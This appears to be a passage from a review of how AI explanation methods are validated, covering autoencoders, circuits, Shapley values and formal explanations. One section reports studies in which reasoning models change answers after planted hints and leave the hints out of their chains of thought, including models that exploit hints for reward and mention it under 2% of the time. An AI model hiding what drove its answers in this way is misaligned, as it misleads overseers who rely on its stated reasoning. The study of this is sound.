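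The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still turn the same word into similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can find that word. In one untrained network, the description of one feature began with "nouns denoting people who train others", but the passages that activated it most were about staff at a tennis club, simulators for training and Asics shoes. The feature responded to the word "trainers" whatever it meant, so the description was partly wrong, and it also didn't reflect anything the network had learned.

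Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish trained networks from random ones. They computed how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the activity. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but in random networks it stayed low. Given this difference, the researchers accept that autoencoders may find something real in trained models, but argue that a high average score for interpretability doesn't show that they have.

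#### Tests with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each autoencoder had the right number of features and the right level of activity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the TopK type recovered 43%.

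TopK did best in the artificial test, although it was less stable than the penalty type in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. This is a reason not to choose an autoencoder by its stability alone. It doesn't show that stability and accuracy conflict, because the artificial test didn't include the penalty type.

On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge. However, the "close to random" version still had room to learn, because each direction only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. For example, a direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts of something learned at right angles to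 it meets that limit, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the learned part. Such a feature could carry useful information and still be too far from the true direction to count as recovered. The comparison therefore shows that good results on the usual scores don't prove that features are the model's own, but it doesn't show that pure noise would score well.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a network's components that is said to carry out a task. Researchers commonly test a proposed circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking whether the outputs stay the same. This resembles the sufficiency test for highlighted words.

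Passing such a test would be strong evidence if only one explanation could pass it. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence can determine it uniquely. The exclusive-or of two inputs, a and b, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It can be computed as (a or b) and not (a and b), or as (a and not b) or (b and not a), so an explanation of how it is computed may not be identifiable.

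| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | Exclusive-or |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas are right for every input, so the outputs can't show which one a network uses. Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily settle it either, because a network can contain both. Take one with four units:

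h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

h₃ = max(0, a − b), h₄ = max(0, b − a)

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

The units h₁ and h₂ are active for "a or b" and "a and b" respectively, while h₃ and h₄ are active for "a and not b" and "b and not a". For the input (0, 1), each pair adds ½, so the output is 1. If a researcher removes h₃ and h₄, the output falls to ½, which still counts as 1 because it is above 0.25. The answers for the other inputs are also still correct, so she concludes that the network computes "(a or b) and not (a and b)". A colleague who removes h₁ and h₂ instead has equally good evidence that it computes "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

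A stricter test swaps internal values between runs. Suppose the researcher runs the network on (0, 1) but sets h₁ to 0, its value for the input (0, 0). The answer should change to 0 according to her formula, because "a or b" is now 0. The actual output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = ½, which still counts as 1. Her explanation fails because it leaves out the other half of the network.

#### How many explanations pass

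Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass such tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, then ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret the units as logic gates consistent with the activations.

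The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula and looking for units that matched its intermediate steps under the value-swapping test. They tried only two formulas, and both passed perfectly. In total, they found 159 ways to match the two formulas to units in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits by searching only the last few layers.

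These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same formula in different units, so many may differ only by a connection that hardly matters. But when they kept only the simplest explanations in their experiments, more than one remained. They also ask whether it would be reasonable to reject an explanation because it needs one more unit than another.

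Their networks are tiny compared with a language model, and they acknowledge that the problem might be less severe in larger networks. They argue that anyone who believes it is less severe should show why.

#### Circuits in language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can check whether a search method finds the same circuit twice. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the leading method, EAP-IG, finds different circuits when researchers use a new batch of similar prompts or reword the prompts. A modified method, CEAP, substantially reduced the variation between batches. The variation from rewording has another cause, since the paper finds that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. Two researchers using different templates could therefore each find a circuit that is correct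 for their own prompts but is not the model's only circuit for the task.

Some of the variation comes from the search procedure. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), any search for a small circuit has to score components on individual inputs, average the scores over limited data, and decide which components to keep. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and a connection scores 0.49 on one batch and 0.51 on the next. The circuit changes even though the connection's estimated importance barely does, as happens with near-ties in feature rankings. The paper acknowledges that circuits might have a stable core even if their less important parts keep changing.

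### Comparing findings with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from Méloux and colleagues' research group, argues that explanations of AI models need a similar check. For example, researchers used the activations of a language model with random weights to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive.

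The proposed check extends the randomisation tests for attribution maps to other kinds of explanation. A researcher applies her method to the trained network and records a score, such as the share of outputs that a circuit reproduces. She then repeats the whole procedure on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose her circuit reproduces 90% of the outputs. If three of 20 randomised networks yield circuits that do as well, p is 4/21, or 0.19, so her result is weak evidence that training produced the circuit. If none does, p is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The paper also suggests comparisons that need less compute for large models, such as randomising one block of the network or shuffling the labels.

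A low p-value rules out different things depending on the comparison. Keeping the learned token representations and randomising everything else tests whether a finding was already present in the words. Randomising the token representations as well would not test this.

The paper itself calls the test a low bar. In the four-unit network, both circuits could easily outscore circuits from random networks, so the test wouldn't help choose between them. The paper proposes reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence, or running experiments that distinguish between them, such as the swap of h₁. It adds that more data doesn't help if the explanations make the same predictions for every experiment considered.

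### Reasons that a model states in words

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Training doesn't guarantee that this text includes everything that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

One can test this by planting an influence, as researchers do with watermarks in photographs. They put the same multiple-choice question to a model twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model changes its answer to the hinted one, the hint probably caused the change, and an honest account would mention it. The measure is

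faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers changed to the hinted one

In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, so a longer explanation was not necessarily more complete. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

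#### Later measurements

Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently do better.

These rates depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure accepted any passage with a matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

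| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

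The large gap for the professor hint probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and giving it as a reason. A chain of thought might note the professor's opinion, appear to work out the answer independently, and arrive at the professor's choice. This would pass the phrase test but still mislead readers about why the model chose that answer. The choice of judge also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and first with the other procedure.

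For the same reason, the 74.8% that Young found for DeepSeek-R1 does not show an improvement on the earlier 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria were broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Some of the omissions may also be accurate, because a model can change its answer when the prompt is worded differently, regardless of what the hint says. Suppose this happens in 6% of runs and a third of those changes match the hinted answer by chance. That 2% of runs would account for about 120 of the 650 changes that Young attributes to the hint about an earlier answer, and leaving the hint out of those explanations would be correct. The same 2% would matter much less for the hint about unauthorised access, which changed 3,232 answers.

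A user who sees only the final answer gets much less information. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the information, but final answers are usually short summaries that leave out most of the working, so the gap doesn't show that models treat hints differently from the rest of their working.

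Models can give false reasons even without hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to logically contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were "still not entirely faithful".

Young's measurements are the most recent of these. They cover models from 2025 and early 2026 but none of the leading proprietary systems, and newer models could do better or worse.

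#### Asking a model to explain its answer

Researchers can also ask a language model directly for the kinds of explanation that other methods compute. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They also asked the models for feature attributions and counterfactuals along with their answers. The ten datasets included three new synthetic ones that the models can't have seen in training.

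The explanations often changed with the wording of the prompt, matched the models' behaviour poorly, and disagreed with the counterfactual evidence. For instance, a model might generate an explanation that two cameras match mainly because of their resolution, and that they would not match if the resolution were different. When the resolution is changed and the model is run again, it may still report a match. Such a result is firmer evidence against an explanation than a low faithfulness score is against an attribution, because the score depends on the choice of test, while rerunning the model shows directly whether the answer changes.

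Post hoc methods built for this task were significantly more reliable, but they query the model many times, which is expensive for a large language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore designed Ellmer, which uses the model's own explanation to choose where a post hoc method starts its search. Its explanations were comparable in quality to those from the post hoc methods, at as little as a tenth of the cost. A self-explanation can thus be a useful starting guess even when it isn't reliable enough to use alone. The study covers only one task, and free-text reasoning about other subjects may be more or less accurate.

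### Can several explanations all be useful?

Some researchers reply that a model need not have a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss this defence and compare it with physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but give the same predictions. On this view, if an explanation lets people predict or control a model, it doesn't matter that another does too. Paulo and Belrose take a similar position when they call an autoencoder's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations.

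The defence works well for explanations at different levels. "The network outputs 1 when its inputs differ" and the list of units and weights are both true descriptions of the four-unit network. A user can predict outputs from the first but needs the second to edit the network.

This defence works less well for the two formulas, because they describe the same level. If "the network computes (a or b) and not (a and b)" means only that this formula predicts the outputs, both researchers are right. But if it means that the network depends on a unit for "a or b", it implies that disabling h₁ will change the answer for the input (0, 1), and the answer stays the same. The defence therefore works only if the formulas are not taken to describe the model's actual mechanism, and in that case they give no basis for predicting what happens when someone changes a part.

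The defence also doesn't remove the need for tests. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, people can choose what to explain, what form the explanation takes, and how to measure its errors, but once they have chosen, some explanations are objectively better than others. Even a claim that an explanation is useful needs a comparison, since a feature from a random network might be just as useful for the same task.

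Useful features can support some safety claims but not others. If suppressing a feature reliably stops a model from giving out private information, a developer can suppress it for that purpose without knowing whether it is a basic unit of the model's computation. But she can't conclude that no other feature would make the model give out private information.

Defending a model's stated reasons amounts to treating them as arguments instead of explanations. A mathematician can check a model's proof without knowing how the model found it. The same goes for a claim that two camera records match because their model numbers are identical. But a valid argument for an answer doesn't show that the model would have given the same answer without the professor's hint.

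## What theoretical validation would require

To validate an explanation method by theory, someone has to state what its explanations claim and prove that those claims hold under stated conditions. Haufe and colleagues argue that researchers usually design an algorithm first and then look for uses for it. They propose working in a different order:

1. Find out what a particular group of users needs to know.
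2. State that need as a formal problem, so that an answer can be right or wrong.
3. Design a method for that problem.
4. Prove that the method meets the formal requirements.
5. Test the method on data with known answers.
6. Improve it in other respects, such as speed or stability.

By this standard, most work on making explanations more robust or more consistent with each other comes too early, because it belongs in the last step. The proposal would also produce many specialised methods instead of a few general ones, since a doctor, a patient and a regulator may ask different questions about the same model.

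### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a lender has rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000. She expects a pay rise of up to 5% before she reapplies, and she wants to know whether it could count against her. The claim to check is that raising her income by up to 5% never lowers her score. If f is the model, x is her application and x_r is the same application with £r more income, the claim is

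f(x_r) − f(x) ≥ 0 for every whole number r from 1 to 1,500

| Part of the claim | In this example |
| --- | --- |
| Quantity | The change in her score, f(x_r) − f(x) |
| Admissible inputs | Her application with an income from £30,001 to £31,500, in whole pounds |
| Assumptions | The lender keeps the same model, which always gives the same application the same score |
| Error bound | The largest share of pay rises that could still lower her score |

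If the model also uses the ratio of debt to income, an admissible input with a different income must also have a different ratio. With debts of £9,000, a 5% rise in her income lowers the ratio from 0.30 to 0.29. A check that kept it at 0.30 would test an application that nobody could submit.

The simplest method is to run the model on all 1,500 incomes. If none of them lowers her score, the claim is proven and the error bound is zero. If queries are slow or expensive, an auditor can test a random sample instead. If 1% or more of the rises would lower the score, the chance that 300 random queries all miss them is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 random queries find no violation, the violation rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

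This supports "rarely" but not "never", because 1% of 1,500 pay rises is still 15. If the score dipped at only ten of the 1,500 incomes, 300 random queries would miss the dip about 13% of the time. The 1% is also calculated as if all rises were equally likely. If her employer only gives rises in multiples of £500, only three incomes matter, and the auditor should check them.

An auditor who knows something about the model's structure can prove more with fewer queries. Suppose the score changes by at most 0.002 points for each extra pound. The auditor checks every tenth pound, which takes 150 queries. Every unchecked income is within £5 of a checked one, so its score is at most 0.01 points lower than the checked score. If no checked score is below the applicant's current one, no rise in income can lower her score by more than 0.01 points. This argument doesn't work for a decision tree, because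 a tiny change in income can make its score jump.

One could test the random check on models built with a dip that covers exactly 1% of the rises, so that the right answer is known. The check should miss the dip in about 5% of runs. If it misses the dip in 20%, the program or the proof's assumptions contain a mistake. The program may, for instance, keep drawing the same incomes. One might then refine the check to use fewer queries or to tell the applicant which rise would lower her score.

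Most explanation problems are harder to test than this one. Haufe and colleagues point to benchmarks such as real brain scans with artificial lesions added, where researchers know which part of the image is related to the label. As with planted watermarks, a model may not use the whole lesion, so the benchmark has to match the claim being tested.

#### What the income claim leaves out

Even a complete proof would cover only the score. It would not show that people who earn more are more likely to repay, or that the lender's model predicts repayment well. Testing those claims requires data about borrowers, which queries to the model cannot supply.

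The claim also doesn't account for other changes that come with the pay rise. If the applicant earns more by changing jobs, her years in her current job fall to zero, which could lower her score. The lender might also retrain the model before she reapplies.

The result also does not carry over to other applicants. A lender could test 300 random applicants, each with one random pay rise, and find no violation. The violation rate over all applicants and rises would again be below about 1%, but every pay rise might still lower the score for nearly 1% of applicants.

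### Why axioms are not enough

Much existing theory about explanations consists of axioms, general rules that attributions should obey. Completeness is one, and Sundararajan and colleagues add sensitivity, which has two parts. A feature must get a non-zero attribution if an input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs, and it must get zero if the model doesn't depend on it.

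Haufe and colleagues regard such axioms as meaningful sanity checks, but not as a definition of a correct explanation. For example, the earlier rule that ignored signs in the linear loan score satisfies completeness and both parts of sensitivity, but it makes debt look helpful.

Further axioms can exclude this rule. Only Shapley values meet Lundberg and Lee's conditions, once the user has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. But the only method that meets a list of conditions may still not answer the user's question. The impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods implies that models can have identical Shapley values even if they respond in opposite ways to a small pay rise.

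The applicant needs a theorem that connects the attribution to her claim. One exists for linear models, where if her income is above the baseline and its attribution is positive, any pay rise increases her score.

### When Shapley values recover a model exactly

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a guarantee that covers many non-linear models. They consider models that are sums of separate parts, each depending on at most n features:

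f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over sets S of at most n features

With n = 1, the model adds up one curve per feature. With n = 2, it can also include joint effects of pairs of features, such as a high income counting for more when savings are also high. Ordinary Shapley values divide each joint effect equally among the features involved. Bordt and von Luxburg extend them to n-Shapley values, which also give attributions to groups of up to n features.

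The models A = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and B = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ both output 4 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Attribution at (1, 1) | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 2-Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 2-Shapley value of the pair | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary Shapley values are the same for both models, although doubling x₁ would raise the output to 6 in A and 7 in B. The 2-Shapley values recover the parts of each model. The theorem guarantees that n-Shapley values do this whenever no part of the model involves more than n features, as long as the marginal method is used to fill in missing features. With the conditional method, the features must also be independent. The parts depend on the choice of baseline, because the same function can be split in several ways.

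Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the guarantee with ordinary software by training a model with one curve per feature on census travel data and running KernelSHAP on it. For the feature they plotted, the KernelSHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's curve. The theorem is the type of result Haufe and colleagues ask for, because it states which models it covers and what each value equals.

The guarantee becomes less useful as models get more complicated. With 20 features, a full explanation with n = 3 contains 1,350 numbers, one for each feature, pair and group of three. These numbers also get harder to estimate. In tests with up to a million samples, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a joint effect of three features precisely but could only detect an effect of seven features, and small samples produced effects that didn't exist. Bordt and von Luxburg say they don't claim that Shapley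 values suit every model.

Von Luxburg drew a more pessimistic conclusion in a talk at an explainability workshop. According to a blog post by an attendee who signs as Jessica, von Luxburg's message was that the guarantees work in simple settings where people hardly need explanations, and offer little for deep networks with many features. That is largely right for someone who already has a readable model, but the theorem is still useful for testing software, because a program that can't recover a known additive model must have a bug or too few samples.

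### Explanations with logical guarantees

Another line of research replaces attributions with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take, and from which no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. This guarantee is a strict version of the sufficiency test for highlighted words. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) argues that the best-known explanation methods give unsound or redundant results, and that abductive explanations are sound and free of redundancy.

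Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor (x₁), or both a steady job (x₂) and a clean credit record (x₃). The rule is "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)". An applicant has all three, so her input is (1, 1, 1) and the lender approves her.

| Values held fixed | Could the decision change? | Abductive explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | No |
| x₁ | No | Yes |
| x₂ | Yes | No |
| x₃ | Yes | No |
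| x₂ and x₃ | No | Yes |
| x₁ and x₂ | No | No, because x₁ is enough |
| x₁ and x₃ | No | No, because x₁ is enough |

{x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both provably correct, but they have no features in common, so a measure of agreement based on shared features would give them a score of zero. Proof therefore rules out false explanations but can leave several true ones. For example, if a lender approves anyone who meets at least five of ten conditions, an applicant who meets all ten has 252 abductive explanations, one for each choice of five.

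The standard way to find one is to release the features one at a time, as *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes. If releasing a feature could change the output, the program fixes that feature again. Starting with x₁ gives {x₂, x₃}, because a steady job and a clean record are enough without a guarantor. Starting with x₂ gives {x₁}. A lender who chooses the order could therefore influence which true explanation an applicant gets.

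In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) also describes contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the output if their values changed. For the approved applicant these are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, because she would lose the loan only if she lost her guarantor and either her job or her clean record. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. Otherwise, the output could change while the supposedly sufficient values stayed fixed.

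The same definitions show that an explanation read from a readable model can include redundant reasons. Suppose the lender's rule is written as a decision tree that checks the applicant's job first and her guarantor second. Her path through the tree is "steady job, guarantor, approve", but the guarantor alone was enough for approval. Marques-Silva reports that paths in decision trees can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary features.

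A common objection is that the guarantee covers inputs that never occur. To explain a decision about a 20-year-old, the program may have to check 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience. If the model's output would differ for these impossible people, the explanation includes extra features to exclude them. Marques-Silva describes addressing this by learning restrictions on the inputs from data, but the guarantee then depends on those restrictions being right. Explanations can also be too long for people to follow. A shorter set of features may be enough if the user accepts a small stated probability that the output changes.

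### Counterexamples to Shapley values

Logical explanations also provide a standard for judging attributions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise. They found that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values and relevant ones can have a value of zero.

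One of their examples is like a lender that judges existing customers by their credit record and new customers by their income. An existing customer with a bad record and a high income is rejected. The only abductive explanation is that she is an existing customer with a bad record, so her income is irrelevant. But if every combination of features is equally likely, her income has a Shapley value of ⅛, because the Shapley value includes the effect of income when nothing else is known about an applicant. In that case, a high income raises the chance of approval from ½ to ¾.

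Marques-Silva gives a case that is harder to defend. A model outputs 0.5 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 4.5 if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, 2.25 if x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 2), the model outputs 0.5.

| Feature | Effect of changing only this feature | SHAP score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | Output falls from 0.5 to 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | None | −0.0625 |
| x₃ | None at either of its other values | −0.25 |

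The only feature that matters at this input, x₁, has a score of exactly zero because its contributions cancel when averaged over all orders of revealing the features. Revealing x₁ first lowers the expected output from 0.8125 to 0.5, while revealing it after x₃ raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features above three, there is also a yes-or-no model and an input for which an irrelevant feature has a Shapley value at least as large in absolute value as any other feature's. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes this to averaging over sets of features. It argues that some sets should not count when explaining an output, even though any group of players may form a team in a game.

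#### Replies to the counterexamples

A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. The SHAP scores in the table correctly account for the difference between 0.5 and the average output of 0.8125, and they were not meant to show which values are sufficient for the output. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to a related objection, that the result depends on how one defines an explanation. It shows that a feature irrelevant under its definition stays irrelevant if one considers only the explanations with the fewest features. This doesn't answer the defender, because both definitions are about what is sufficient for the output.

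The counterexample also depends on what the input is compared with. With the single baseline (0, 0, 0) instead of an average over all inputs, the Shapley values are ½ for x₁ and 0 for the other two, which matches the logical explanation. But the same baseline makes the customer example worse, because the irrelevant income gets ½ and the relevant credit record gets 0.

The criticism is sound for anyone who reads a score of zero as "this feature played no part". Changing x₁ changes the output, which anyone can check without adopting a particular definition of explanation. The counterexamples don't show how often trained models behave like this, though Huang and Marques-Silva report that such problems were not at all uncommon in their experiments. They also compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values for a class of models where exact calculation is feasible. The two feature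 rankings almost never matched, so estimation error added to the conceptual problem.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring features by how they occur in the full list of abductive explanations, so irrelevant features score zero. But for a complex model, producing that list can take far more computation than estimating Shapley values.

### The cost of proof on large models

A program can free a feature only if it proves that no combination of values for the freed features changes the output. Marques-Silva notes that finding one explanation this way is fast for decision trees and for models whose output can only rise as each feature rises. It is hard in the worst case for random forests, though modern solvers can often do it. It remains difficult for medium and large neural networks.

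*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) measured how long verified explanations take to compute for image classifiers. Each pixel could change by only up to 25% of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 3–6% for colour photographs. Even with these small changes, a standard explanation took about 45 minutes per digit on a network with 25,000 non-linear units, and over seven hours per photograph on a network with 230,000. The larger network has 17 million parameters, and Llama 3 8B has over 450 times as many.

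The explanations were also too large to be informative. On the larger network, the standard explanation of a digit covered 452 of 784 pixels on average. The program had 60 seconds for each proof and had to include the pixel whenever time ran out. None of the included pixels came with an example showing that it could change the label.

De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels into three groups: those proven unnecessary, those for which the program found a change of label, and those it couldn't resolve. For the digits on the larger network, this gave 207 pixels in the second group and 249 in the third. The approach also cut the time per photograph from over seven hours to under two. Reporting unresolved pixels separately is more honest than mixing them with the rest, but the averages for the larger network come from only three images per dataset. The guarantee covers only small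 changes in brightness, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone covered part of the picture.

Restricting the type of model can reduce the computation that proofs require. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. Each proof then involves only a small network, and the number of proofs grows with the logarithm of the number of features instead of exponentially. According to the paper, the necessary proofs don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models. Developers who need guarantees may have to choose a suitable model before training, because adding the guarantees afterwards could be infeasible.

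### How rarely researchers define the problem

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how often explainability research takes the steps that Haufe and colleagues recommend. They used a language model to analyse 617 conference papers. Of these, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, but only 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability. Although 56% reported tests of faithfulness, only 11% included a user study.

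These figures describe what papers claim, not the quality of the work. The researchers checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and they agreed with it on 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be between about 70% and 96%. The 77% would probably still be a majority after correction, but the 11% could be quite inaccurate, since a few mistaken answers per hundred papers would change it substantially. In a smaller sample from 2025, the share with formal definitions was 0% at a computer vision conference and 4% at a language processing conference, so the low figure is not limited to one set of venues.

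Their survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods had similar results. Of the respondents, 52.9% had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research or testing. When asked how they had evaluated correctness, 14.7% said they hadn't, but thought the explanations would be right because they matched their expectations. Another 8.8% hadn't evaluated them and weren't sure. Yet 76.5% said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. About 71% of the respondents worked at universities, so the survey is weak evidence about everyday practice in banks or hospitals.

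The paper ends with a checklist for new work on explanations:

- It defines precisely what the explanation is for and whom it serves.
- It makes claims that an experiment could refute.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that fits the stated aim.
- It describes a concrete use in the real world.
- It evaluates the explanation with people in the intended setting.

The income claim meets most of the requirements on this list. It has a definite user and purpose, and a single pay rise that lowers the score would refute it. It would not meet the last one until someone checked that applicants understand the answer. They might, for example, take "a pay rise won't lower your score" to mean "a pay rise will get you the loan".

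### Does theory have to come first?

One objection Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss is that the field may be too immature for foundations, because many current methods are so flawed that refining them would waste effort. They reply that foundations can be a clear statement of goals and tests rather than theorems about existing methods, and that such a statement would apply to future methods too.

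Another objection is that new methods can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. The researchers accept that quick experiments give quick feedback, but think that neglecting principles wastes more effort in the long run. They don't measure that wasted effort or the effect of waiting for theory, so this remains a judgement about research strategy.

The most serious objection is that theory often follows practice. Deep learning produced working systems long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that progress in deep learning was easy to measure, because anyone could see whether a new network made fewer mistakes on a benchmark. Explanation research has no comparable measure, so researchers can keep producing methods without learning which are better.

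This reply is persuasive, but it supports a weaker conclusion than "theory first". If what is missing is a measure of success, a good experiment could supply one without a formal theory. Tests with randomised networks revealed the flaws of guided backpropagation before Sixt and colleagues explained mathematically why such methods fail. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that researchers can start from a definition, a test or a practical need, as long as the parts eventually fit together. Haufe and colleagues are stricter about the order. Their order is safer for a method that will support medical or legal decisions, but exploratory research can reasonably begin with an experiment.

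### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Some researchers would judge an explanation mainly by whether it helps someone do a task. On this view, a developer who finds more bugs with attribution maps has good reason to use them, even if nobody can state what the maps mean. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly agree. They want studies to measure whether people perform better with explanations, rather than whether people find them convincing.

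Such studies are expensive, so the proposal is to use automatic scores only after checking that they predict human performance on the task. Suppose researchers want to know which attribution method best helps developers notice watermarks. They would first measure how often developers succeed with each method, then see whether a deletion test ranks the methods in the same order. If the rankings differ, the deletion test can't replace the study, however precisely it is defined.

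Haufe and colleagues warn that practical benefit doesn't prove an explanation correct. Users may adapt their judgement to wrong explanations they have seen before, which makes later explanations look right. This is a particular danger when a study measures success by agreement with experts who have used the same tool. Comparing a doctor's diagnoses with later biopsy results would avoid this circularity. Any improvement in diagnosis would then be real, but it still wouldn't show that the tissue the explanation highlighted was related to the disease.

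Measuring whether people rely on a model appropriately is also difficult. Jessica points out that many studies count following a wrong output as over-reliance. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, a doctor alone is right in 70%, and the doctor can't tell which cases the model gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow the model every time, but these studies would count 10% of her decisions as over-reliance. An explanation that made her follow the model less often could improve her reliance score while making her diagnoses worse.

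Usefulness is also averaged over people and cases, but some users need a particular claim to be true. A study might find that applicants who see attributions make better choices on average. The attributions could still mislead the woman expecting a pay rise, and a check of the 1,500 possible incomes would show directly whether they do.

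## Do imperfect explanations still catch most model errors?

Defenders of explanation methods often argue that they catch most errors despite being imperfect. This could mean that explanations help a developer find a systematic fault in a model, such as reliance on a watermark, or that they help a user notice that a single output, such as a diagnosis, is wrong. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other. The wolf classifier was badly flawed but labelled wolves in snow correctly, while a sound model still gets some cases wrong.

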